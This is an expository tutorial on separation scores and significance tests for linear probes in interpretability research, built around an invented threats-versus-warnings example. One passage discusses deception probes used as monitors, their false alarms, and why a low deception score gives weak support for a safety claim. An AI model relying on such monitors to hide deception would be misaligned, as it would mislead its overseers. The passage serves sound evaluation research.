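# Separation scores and significance tests in exploratory interpretability research

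## What a separation score is and what a significance test adds

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. One common method is to look for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates examples of one concept from examples of another, such as true statements from false ones. Researchers then report how far apart the two groups lie as a single number, called a separation score. Two popular scores are the AUC, which is the probability that a random example of one concept lies further along the direction than a random example of the other (0.5 is chance), and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. A significance test then compares the observed score with the scores that would occur if the effect of interest were absent.

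### Activations, directions and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that mix in information from the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token. An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

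A direction is another vector in that space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives one number per example. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe does this with one direction and a cut-off. Examples that project above the cut-off get one label, and the rest get the other.

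Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing what they measure. Neuroscientists had faced the statistical problem earlier, when they trained classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person was seeing or hearing. With many measurements and few examples, it is hard to judge whether a classifier's accuracy is more than luck. *Robust discrimination between EEG responses to categories of environmental sounds* (2014) computed its AUC on recordings that were not used to choose the classifier, and compared it with results from 200 reshufflings of the labels. The best-known warning came in 2009, when a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people.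 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story for interpretability researchers, whose field now has similar problems.

The two usual ways to get a direction from a concept pair are difference of means and logistic regression. Difference of means needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of one concept from that of the other, w = μ₁ − μ₀. Logistic regression fits weights w and an intercept b so that σ(w·a + b), a number between 0 and 1, is high for activations a of one concept and low for those of the other. The direction is w. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression uses every training activation and so can find a direction that separates the classes better.

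A direction can separate the classes better and still match the concept less well. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes how this happens when a second feature varies independently of the concept but its direction is not perpendicular to the concept's. As a toy example in two dimensions, suppose truth moves a point by +1 or −1 along the horizontal axis, and an unrelated feature, such as formality, moves it by +1 or −1 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). True statements then sit at (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), and false ones at (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8). Formality averages out within each class, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which lies along the truth axis. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which here is (0.8, −0.6), about 37 degrees off the truth axis. Projected onto that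 direction, every true statement lands on 0.8 and every false one on −0.8. This separates the classes more cleanly than the truth axis does, because the direction is tilted to cancel out formality.

### The running example

In this invented example, a researcher chooses 20 concepts and writes 100 prompts for each. The prompts are independent in the sense that no two share a template or source text. The model has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, which she reads at the last token of each prompt. She uses half of each concept's prompts to fit directions and the other half to score them. The 20 concepts form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

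The split into halves matters because each pair has only 100 prompts for fitting, while each activation has 4,096 numbers. With so many more numbers than prompts, a probe can fit even arbitrary labels, and Alain and Bengio warned that its readings would then be "entirely meaningless".

Suppose the researcher chose one pair, threats and warnings, and layer 16 before she ran anything. She computes the difference of means from the 50 threats and 50 warnings in the fitting half and projects the other 50 of each onto it. For convenience, she rescales the results so that the warnings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A histogram of the warnings then shows a hump that peaks near 0, with nearly all of its mass between −2 and 2. The threats form a hump of the same width that peaks near 1, and the two humps overlap from about −1 to 2. A cut-off at 0.5, halfway between the peaks, puts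 about 35 of the 50 threats on the correct side and does equally well with the warnings. Cohen's d is 1.0 and the AUC is 0.76, which means that a randomly drawn threat has a higher value than a randomly drawn warning about three times in four.

### Description, inference and interpretation

The score of 0.76 is the size of the separation in these data. The researcher measured all 100 held-out prompts, so no significance test is needed to describe the separation among them.

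Whether the separation would recur in new data of the same kind has to be inferred, and a significance test addresses the uncertainty in that inference. Another 50 threats and 50 warnings written in the same way would give a somewhat different AUC, perhaps 0.71 or 0.80, and a direction that doesn't distinguish threats from warnings can score well on a small set by chance.

New prompts in the fitting half would also change the direction, sometimes by a lot. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions separately to two halves of a dataset and measured their agreement as the cosine of the angle between them. For English text in one model, with activations from the last token, agreement was 0.858 for difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression. For Yoruba text in the same model, it was 0.105 and −0.016, so the two halves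 gave nearly unrelated directions. The comparison used one fixed strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights) and did not try layers chosen to suit the probe, so it does not settle how the two methods rank.

Interpretation concerns what causes the separation, and a test on the same kind of data helps little with that. If the researcher tends to use the word "you" in threats but not in warnings, the direction may track that word. If it does, new prompts she writes with the same habit will separate just as well, and she can soundly infer that the score will recur, but the separation will reflect the use of "you" rather than the difference between threats and warnings.

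Marks and Tegmark encountered this problem. In their simple statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A direction fitted to those statements alone might have tracked probable text rather than truth. To help distinguish the two, they also used negated versions of the statements, for which the correlation was −0.63, and a dataset of likely and unlikely text that was neither true nor false.

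*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) goes further and argues that we should expect to find a direction with high accuracy. The paper looks at prompts in which the user's instructions conflict with the system's, and a model that sometimes follows one and sometimes the other must encode the difference somewhere. The paper therefore compares its direction with a classifier given only surface features of the prompt. The direction's best score was 0.97, 17 points above that baseline. This gap is the interesting result, and a comparison with chance would not have shown it.

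*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes much the same distinction in its list of failure modes. It classifies variation across datasets and random seeds as estimation error, which standard statistics can handle. It lists a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims as a separate failure. Its example is a researcher who shows that a linear probe can decode a concept and reports that the network computes it.

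### The terms of a test

A null hypothesis is the assumption that the effect of interest is absent. In the running example, it is that the labels "threat" and "warning" are unrelated to the held-out activations, so any gap between the two humps is due to chance.

The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, an AUC of 0.76 or higher from 50 threats and 50 warnings would occur less than once in 100,000 repetitions. The researcher can calculate the p-value with a formula or estimate it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the score each time.

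An effect size measures how large a difference is, on a scale that does not grow just because the sample gets larger. The AUC of 0.76 and the d of 1.0 are effect sizes, as is any separation score of this type.

A confidence interval gives a range of effect sizes rather than a single value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes the 95% interval as the set of all effect sizes that would give a p-value above 0.05 if each were tested as the hypothesis. For threats and warnings, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.85, which is well above 0.5 but leaves open whether the separation is modest or strong. Over many valid experiments, 95% of such intervals will contain the true value, which here is the AUC that this direction would reach over all prompts of the same kind. The 95% is not the chance that the next experiment's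 result will fall inside this interval. In a simulation cited in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), about 83.4% of the means from repeat experiments fell inside the original interval.

Exploratory analysis generates hypotheses from data, and confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed before the data were seen. The researcher is exploring when she ranks all 190 pairs at all 32 layers to see what stands out. To confirm a result, she would write down a hypothesis such as "threats project higher than warnings at layer 16" and then score new prompts. In *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) hold that research on computational methods needs both kinds of analysis, which they treat as ends of a continuum. They also argue that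 most published methodological studies are exploratory, including some presented as confirmatory. A search over layers and concept pairs fits their description of exploratory research, although they were not writing about interpretability.

### What a p-value is not

The calculation of a p-value assumes the null hypothesis, so it does not give the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and one minus the p-value is not the probability that the finding is true. Suppose the researcher labels her prompts by flipping a coin, so that the labels have nothing to do with the activations. About one time in a hundred she will still get a p-value of 0.01 or less, even though the null hypothesis is true. To get from a p-value to the probability of a hypothesis, one needs to know or assume how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand and how probable such data would be if it were true.

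A p-value also doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) point out that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. With 5,000 held-out prompts per concept, an AUC of 0.52 would have a p-value of about 0.0003, although the two distributions of scores would be almost impossible to tell apart by eye. With five prompts per concept, a much larger AUC of 0.76 would have a p-value of about 0.11. Prompts are often easy to generate in interpretability research, so a small p-value may reflect little more than a large number of prompts.

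These mistakes are common among people who use statistics professionally. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results, with over 15,000 participants. In one of the earliest, from 1986, 70 academic psychologists judged six statements about a result with a p-value of 0.01. All six were false, but three were each accepted by 60% to 86% of the psychologists. In a later survey of 418 academic psychologists in Spain, 35.2% agreed that a statistically significant result implies an important effect.

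Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, so a small one may mean only that an assumption other than the null hypothesis was wrong. One assumption is that the prompts are independent, and another is that nobody picked the result for its small p-value. The comparison of threats and warnings meets the second assumption only because the researcher chose the pair and the layer in advance. Had she searched all 190 pairs at 32 layers, she would have had 6,080 p-values to pick from, and about six of them would fall at or below 0.001 even if no pair separated at all.

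## Which claims need a test

The researcher in the running example could cite her AUC of 0.76 in support of five different claims about threats and warnings:

- The direction separates these 100 held-out prompts with an AUC of 0.76.
- It would also separate new threats and warnings written in the same way.
- It separates them better at layer 16 than at layer 8.
- The separation comes from the model's training and not just from the words in the prompts.
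- The model uses the direction when it produces a response.

### What each claim requires

The claim about these 100 prompts only describes them, so it needs no test. It does need a correct calculation and an honest account of where the number came from. A score she found by searching can also be a description. Results on new prompts would not change whether "the highest of 6,080 scores was 0.93" is true of her data.

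The claim about new prompts needs either a test against chance or a confidence interval, such as the one from 0.67 to 0.85 around her AUC. How broadly the claim applies depends on what she sampled. If all her threats had come from five templates, a claim about threats in general would rest on five observations rather than 50.

A comparison between layers needs a test of the difference. Suppose the AUC is 0.58 at layer 7 and 0.60 at layer 8. Each AUC has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 0.06, so the gap of 0.02 could easily be noise. The p-values against chance are about 0.08 and 0.04, but the fact that only layer 8 passes a 0.05 threshold does not show that it separates the concepts and layer 7 does not. To test the gap, a researcher can resample the prompts many times, recompute both AUCs on each resample and look at the spread of the difference. Using the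 same resample for both layers keeps each prompt's two values together, which matters because neighbouring layers tend to misplace the same prompts.

Which layer appears to separate the classes best can depend on the score. For one dataset and model in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), Cohen's d along the difference of means peaked at layer 14, while the AUC of a trained probe kept rising until layer 27.

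Even a clear difference between layers may not have the cause the researcher proposes. A concept's direction can turn a good deal from one layer to the next, and Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, proposed choosing a layer after it settles. For 17 concepts in 29 models, he compared a layer just past the region where separation peaks with the peak itself. The later layer did better in 341 of the 493 cases (69.2%, p = 0.0013). Compared with control layers at a similar depth, it did better in only 53.3% (p = 0.456). Henry concludes that the later layer beats the peak because it is later, and that the point where the direction settles has no special advantage.

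To show that training produced the separation, the researcher needs to test the difference between her score of 0.76 and the score on the same text from an untrained copy of the model, or from a classifier that uses only the words. Comparing 0.76 with scores from shuffled labels is not enough. If her threats use "you" more often than her warnings do, a network with random weights may also separate the two sets, because it still gives "you" a different vector from other words. Shuffling the labels removes that separation too, so 0.76 would exceed the shuffled scores whether or not training contributed to it.

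Beating a shuffled-label baseline shows that activations carry information about the labels, but not that a probe detects the intended property. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes to predict from activations whether answers to medical questions were correct. The probes reached AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77, against an average of 0.488 with shuffled labels, and the paper concludes that they detect correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states". The comparison doesn't establish this, because if correct and incorrect answers differed in length, for example, a probe that detected only length could also beat the shuffled baseline.

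Testing the claim that the model uses the direction requires an intervention. The researcher changes the activations along the direction while the model runs, and checks whether the output changes more than it does for random directions of the same length. A test of separation cannot replace this, because a network can carry information at one layer that no later layer uses.

### When a test matters

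Suppose the AUC had been 1.00 on the 100 held-out prompts. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, the chance that all 50 threats would score above all 50 warnings is about one in 10²⁹, since there are about that many ways to choose 50 prompts out of 100. The chance would still be negligible after a search over 6,080 combinations of pair and layer. A formal test would add nothing, and the researcher would do better to look for a confound, such as a word that appears in every threat and in no warning.

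This reasoning requires many independent prompts. With ten per concept, a perfect score would occur by chance one time in 184,756. With three per concept, it would occur one time in 20, so a perfect separation of three threat templates from three warning templates has a p-value no lower than 0.05, no matter how many prompts the researcher generates from each template.

The independent unit may also be larger than a prompt. Henry based the p-value of 0.0013 on 29 models, because results for different concepts in the same model are related. If he had treated all 493 cases as independent, a simple test of wins against losses would have given a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) likewise counts each random seed as one observation when it compares activations.

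A test can also show whether a middling score is distinguishable from chance. In the medical study, the best layer under shuffled labels reached an AUC of 0.622 for one combination of model and writing style, so a real score of 0.62 would have been unremarkable. A score of 0.77 was well above any that the shuffled labels produced.

Picking the best layer raises the score even when there is nothing to find. In the same shuffled results, scores averaged 0.488 across all layers but about 0.56 for the best layers. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports a best-layer score. It looks for directions that distinguish a language model's successful attempts at a problem from its failed ones, and it scores them on problems not used for fitting. But it chooses the layer by the same scores that it reports, as the paper openly states. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether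 a model has trained on benchmark questions, avoids the problem by fixing a single number in advance.

The researcher had fixed the pair and the layer beforehand, so her AUC of 0.76 was very unlikely to be luck. If she had instead searched all 6,080 combinations and reported the best result, a score that high could have turned up by chance in as many as one search in 45.

### Does exploratory work need formal inference?

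Suppose the researcher ranks all 190 pairs to decide which to study next. People who have thought about the statistics of exploratory work disagree on whether the ranking itself needs significance tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test their claims against explicit null hypotheses. It says this takes little computation, since 20 random draws are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. It makes an exception for exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. This exempts the ranking only while she uses it to generate hypotheses. If she builds a monitor because threats and warnings ranked highest, she is relying on a hypothesis, and the exemption no longer applies.

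Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) take a more relaxed view of description in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They argue that explanations of a model, including probes, are statistics in much the same sense as a mean or a median, because they reduce a complicated function to a few numbers. They think such a number needs, above all, an interpretation, by which they mean a clear relation to a question somebody has.

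An AUC easily meets this standard, since it measures how often a random threat scores higher than a random warning. It does not show whether adding the direction would make the model more threatening, so their argument does not justify using the score as a premise for steering. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly accepts the descriptive view for questions about what one observes in a network, but objects that many claims in the field are about what would happen under an intervention.

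Claims that seem purely descriptive can also be inferences. Bordt and colleagues give generalisation error as one example of a statistic with a clear interpretation. If it is low, the model will probably label a new observation correctly. But generalisation error is defined over a whole distribution of inputs, and a researcher with 100 held-out prompts can only estimate it.

In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo takes a stricter view of searching. She holds that a claim is unwarranted if the method made it easy to find evidence for it by chance, even if nobody has calculated an error rate. By that standard, the top of the ranking is weak evidence for a real separation even before anyone reuses it.

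Mayo does accept some searches, though. Searching a database for DNA that matches a crime scene is sound, because the police know that a crime took place and have a reliable way to find its source. Some interpretability searches are similar. If a researcher already knows that the model responds differently to threats and warnings with the same surface wording, something inside it must distinguish them, and she can reasonably search 32 layers for the one where the difference is easiest to read. But when she searches 190 pairs for any that separate, she doesn't yet know whether there is anything to find.

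When a p-value is borderline, writing more prompts is often an easier remedy than arguing about standards. If an effect is real and a study has an 80% chance of detecting it at p < 0.05, only about a quarter of the significant p-values will lie between 0.01 and 0.05. A value of 0.04 is therefore a reason to collect more data. The AUC of 0.60 at layer 8 had a p-value of 0.04 with 50 held-out prompts per concept. With 200 per concept, the same AUC would have a p-value of about 0.0003, but if the first result was luck, the AUC would probably move closer to 0.5.

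A researcher who adds prompts should fix the number of extra prompts in advance or test the new ones alone. Mayo quotes a 1963 result that someone who keeps adding data until a test comes out significant will eventually succeed, even if the null hypothesis is true. More prompts of the same kind only help support a premise about prompts of that kind.

Whether a researcher needs to test a ranking of separation scores for significance depends on how she will use it. If she takes the top pair into a steering experiment, a false lead wastes some of her time. She doesn't need to test the separation first, because the experiment measures the model's output directly and can show that the lead is false.

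A monitor is riskier, because it runs on inputs that nobody has labelled and its mistakes can go unnoticed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe deception probes that raise false alarms on honest responses. They found that the choice of instructions for training the probe explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. A developer who trained a probe with one set of instructions and got a small p-value would have learned little about this variation. Matching probes to types of deception raised the AUC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for a single universal probe, but the larger gain comes from picking the best match after seeing the results. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that the larger gain is attainable when the type of deception is known beforehand.

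An untested exploratory score is least acceptable as a premise for a safety claim, such as "the model was not deceiving us, because its deception score stayed low". If such a claim is wrong, there may be no later experiment to expose the mistake. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can help evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A score newly obtained from a ranking may be falsifiable, but nobody has yet reproduced it or used it to predict anything.

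### Two published cases

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a separation score without a significance test. They gave Gemma 2-2B-it, a small language model, 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two sets with a leave-one-out AUC of 1.000. A p-value would have added little. The questions cover only four themes and are not fully independent, but a perfect score would be very unlikely by chance even with ten independent questions of each kind.

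What the probe detects is less clear. The invented names in this set all look invented, and the length of the name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify the entities with 83% accuracy. Galeone and colleagues reply that part of the network also separates obscure real entities from well-known ones, with an AUC of 0.993, and they think the signal reflects how much the model has learned about an entity. It could also reflect how common the name is in text, and more questions of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

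The paper's main claim is that detecting a behaviour and controlling it are different things, and it tests this by adding directions to the model's activations. The difference of means separated real from invented entities perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and make up more answers. The paper also builds a direction from the model's output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". For 100 invented entities, adding this direction reduced the rate of made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. The paper does give a p-value for this effect, which is less extreme than the perfect separation, and it was below 0.001.

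In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) test the structure they find. They had language models answer questions in 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent up to heads of state and global bodies. They then averaged the activations for each role and defined the axis as the mean activation of the top two levels minus that of the bottom two. In Qwen3-8B, the roles' positions on the axis had a rank correlation of 0.947 with their levels. The axis also nearly coincided with the direction along which the roles varied most (cosine 0.972).

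Permutation tests supported that alignment, but two other results were not significant. One was the ordering of the roles, when tested by rebuilding the axis after each shuffle of the labels. This test is demanding because 60 of the 75 roles help define the axis that ranks them, so an axis built from shuffled labels can also rank its own roles well. The result doesn't show that the ordering is an artefact. When Qin and colleagues held roles out, the correlation was still 0.93, which is more direct evidence about new roles.

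The other nonsignificant result was the gap between the top two levels. Qin and colleagues write that positions rise steadily through all five levels. This is true of the averages for these 75 roles in Qwen3-8B, which are 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. But because the last increase is not significant, the averages are weak support for the claim that new roles at the fifth level would score higher than new roles at the fourth.

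So a test would have changed little about the separation that Galeone and colleagues report, while the tests in *The Granularity Axis* show which parts of its ordering are firmer and which are weaker. Both papers also make claims that no test against chance could support. Qin and colleagues call social granularity a "representational primitive", though they acknowledge that a role's scope is correlated with its authority and with institutional vocabulary. In their steering experiment, they added the axis to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 12 prompts about everyday personal problems. The judged scale of the answers rose from 2.00 to 3.17 out of 5, and random directions did not reproduce the shift. This shows that the axis affects behaviour, but an axis that mixed scope with authority could have the same effect.

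## Choosing the separation score

The researcher's AUC of 0.76 and Cohen's d of 1.0 describe the same separation, because the two distributions in her example are normal and equally wide. Real activations often don't follow this pattern, and different scores can then rank two concept pairs in opposite orders.

### Scores along one direction

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a cut-off:

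accuracy = (threats above the cut-off + warnings below it) / all examples

Accuracy depends on the cut-off and on the class balance. If 95 of 100 prompts were warnings, a cut-off above every projection would label everything a warning and give an accuracy of 0.95 with no separation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes, avoids this problem and is 0.5 when there is no separation. In both measures, a threat just above the cut-off counts the same as one far above it.

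The AUC needs no cut-off. It compares every threat with every warning:

AUC = (comparisons in which the threat is higher + half the ties) / all comparisons

With 50 threats and 50 warnings, there are 2,500 pairs, and an AUC of 0.76 means that the threat has the higher projection in about 1,900 of them. Only the order matters, so neither the class balance nor the scale of the projections affects the AUC, and an outlier counts no more than any other example. If the two classes have the same distribution, the expected AUC is 0.5, but it can also be 0.5 when the distributions differ. For example, if half the threats project to the left of all the warnings and half to the right, the AUC is 0.5, although two cut-offs would separate the classes perfectly.

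Cohen's d uses the means m₁ and m₀ of the projected classes and their standard deviations s₁ and s₀. For classes of equal size,

d = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

The standardized difference in means has no cut-off and no units, and it is 0 when the means are equal, even if the spreads differ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* takes the absolute value of the difference, so chance variation alone makes the score positive. With 50 examples per class and no real separation, it would average about 0.16.

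The Fisher ratio is the squared difference between the means divided by the sum of the variances:

F = (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²) = d² / 2

This squared score ranks concept pairs in the same order as the absolute value of d and has the same weaknesses. Squaring also removes the sign, so the score doesn't show which class is higher. Some papers define the score with a different constant, so readers need to check the formula before comparing values across papers.

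### Scores in the full activation space

The Mahalanobis distance compares the mean activations μ₁ and μ₀ without fixing a direction first:

D = √((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀))

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each of the 4,096 numbers varies and how each pair varies together. D equals the largest Cohen's d along any direction. In the earlier toy example of truth and formality, d along the truth axis is 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3, but D is infinite because the classes have no spread along the tilted direction. A large D shows that some direction separates the classes, but that direction may not match the concept.

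D is also hard to estimate. The researcher's 100 fitting prompts per concept pair can vary in at most 98 directions around their class means, so her estimate of Σ has no inverse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler, invertible matrix. Even then, the estimate of D can be far above the true value. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) ran a simulation with 768 dimensions and 300 examples. The true distance was 0, but the plain estimate was 3.24. Estimating the mean difference separately on two halves of the data reduced this to 0.50.

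The choice of direction can matter as much as the choice of score. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computed d for 36 datasets along three directions. The values for difference of means correlated with those for logistic regression, but not significantly with those for linear discriminant analysis, which maximizes the Fisher ratio. Part of the mismatch may be overfitting, because the thesis fitted and scored each direction on the same 1,000 activations.

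The silhouette score measures whether examples lie closer to their own class than to the other. For one example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its class and b its average distance to the other class. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score is the average over all examples. It is close to 0 when the classes coincide and approaches 1 for tight, distant clusters. In a space with thousands of dimensions it can be tiny even when a direction separates the classes almost perfectly. Suppose two classes have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and their means differ by 4 in one of them. Along that dimension d is 4, but the typical distance is 90.5 within a class and 90.6 between classes, so the silhouette is about 0.001.

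| Score | Value with no separation | Does not depend on | Can change a lot with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 if balanced, up to the larger class's share if not | Distance from the cut-off | Cut-off, class balance |
| AUC | 0.5 | Cut-off, class balance, scale | Order of the examples only |
| Cohen's d | 0 | Cut-off, scale | Outliers, spread |
| Fisher ratio | 0 | Cut-off, scale, sign of the difference | Outliers, spread |
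| Mahalanobis distance | 0, but estimates run higher | Cut-off, scale of each coordinate | Outliers, estimate of the covariance |
| Silhouette | About 0 | Cut-off, overall scale | Uninformative dimensions, class balance |

### From Cohen's d to AUC

For normal classes there is an exact conversion between d and AUC. Suppose threats have mean m₁, warnings have mean m₀, and both have standard deviation σ. The difference between a random threat and a random warning is then also normal. Its mean is m₁ − m₀ = dσ, and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², which makes its standard deviation σ√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

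AUC = Φ(dσ / (σ√2)) = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The result also holds for normal classes with unequal variances, as long as d uses the average of the two variances, as in the formula above.

The table also shows what the equal-variance model predicts for the accuracy with a cut-off halfway between the means, which is Φ(d/2), and for the share of threats above a cut-off that only 5% of warnings exceed.

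| d | AUC | Accuracy at the midpoint | Threats caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.540 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.599 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.655 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.691 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.841 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 99% |

The conversion tolerates some departure from normality. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, used it to estimate how well age separated heart-attack patients who died within 30 days from those who survived. For the 9,298 patients, the formula predicted an AUC of 0.760, and the measured value was 0.759. In their simulations, the error grew as the distributions became more skewed.

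The formula was less accurate in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which used it to explain why even random directions separate two kinds of prompt. It predicted an average AUC of 0.570, but the observed average was 0.599. It also failed to track differences between models. The estimated d² varied by a factor of 8.2, while the observed AUC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. The paper therefore offers the formula only as an order-of-magnitude account. Unequal covariances in the two classes are one possible reason for the mismatch.

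### Why "small" and "large" do not carry over

Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following Jacob Cohen. According to Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Cohen chose medium to represent an effect that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, and placed small and large at equal distances on either side. He warned that the terms were relative to the field and even to the research method. They don't transfer well even within psychology. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites corresponding values of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology.

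Cohen had in mind quantities such as height, which nobody had selected to separate the groups, whereas an interpretability researcher picks a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions because it separates them. Activations can also separate groups somewhat without that selection. The random directions in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* had an average AUC equivalent to a d of about 0.35, which would count as small to medium in psychology.

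The spread in the denominator also depends on how varied the prompts are. If the researcher wrote 50 near-copies of one threat and 50 of one warning, the spread within each class would almost vanish and d would rise sharply, even though the model hadn't changed. When Hai and Li replaced templated sentences about men and women with paraphrases, the estimated Mahalanobis distance in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

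What counts as large also depends on the use. A d of 0.8 would be a substantial effect for many psychological treatments, but a monitor with that separation would miss 80% of threats at a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Saturation

The AUC cannot rise once every threat is above every warning, however much further apart the classes move. With 50 examples of each, the average number of the 2,500 comparisons in the wrong order is about six at a d of 4, about 0.5 at a d of 5, and almost zero at a d of 6. The researcher would probably see an AUC of 1.000 for both of two concept pairs with distances of 6 and 12, so she could not use it to rank them. Hai and Li's AUCs were 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and demographic attribute, although the estimated Mahalanobis distances ranged from about 8 to 40.

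Even below the ceiling, equal steps in AUC don't represent equal steps in separation. Reducing d from 1 to 0.5 lowers the AUC by 0.12, but reducing it from 4 to 2 lowers the AUC by only 0.08. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore converts AUC back to d, using d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), to measure how much separation remains when a probe trained on one model is applied to its successor. By that measure, if the transferred probe scores 0.921 and the successor's own probe scores 0.998, the transferred probe has kept only half of the available separation.

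Converting AUC to d with the reversed formula doesn't help when the AUC is at or near 1. One misordered comparison out of 2,500 gives a d of about 4.7, and none gives an infinite d. Computing d directly from the means and standard deviations avoids this, but the difference between a d of 8 and a d of 40 has little practical meaning if neither direction makes any errors. Harder prompts, such as threats and warnings that share most of their wording, would better show which direction still separates the two groups.

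### Cosine similarity and PCA plots

The cosine similarity between two class means is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the means point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It does not depend on the spread within each class, so it cannot show how much the classes overlap. For example, class means of (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, which makes the classes look nearly identical. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class, d along it is 8 and the classes barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.1 and they overlap almost completely.

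The shared 100 in this example represents the large component that trained networks' activations often have in one direction, whatever the input. This component keeps cosines high. In an extreme case from *Lost in State Space* (2026), ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine of 0.9999 in the final state of a Mamba model, an alternative to the transformer. Averaging the same model's outputs over all tokens gave an average cosine of 0.453. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) recommends comparing a cosine with the baseline for unrelated inputs in the same model and layer.

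Subtracting the overall mean removes the shared component, but for a single concept pair with classes of equal size, it also makes the cosine between the class means −1 whether or not the classes overlap. The overall mean lies exactly halfway between the two class means, so they point in opposite directions after the subtraction.

A plot from principal component analysis (PCA) shows the data along the two perpendicular directions in which they vary most. PCA doesn't use the labels, so if threats and warnings form two clean clusters, these examples are separated. But the plot gives no estimate of how much new examples would overlap, and the clusters may reflect prompt length or a shared template. A researcher who can draw 6,080 plots can also choose one with unusually clean clusters.

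A plot without clusters is even weaker evidence, because the separation may lie in a direction with little variance. In the example with a d of 8, the second coordinate has a total variance of about 1. If two other coordinates have variances of 400, PCA will plot those and the classes will look like one cloud. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which studied how a language model represents demographic groups, the first two components held 31% and 20% of the variance after centring, so a plot of them would have left out about half of it.

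### Two scores, two rankings

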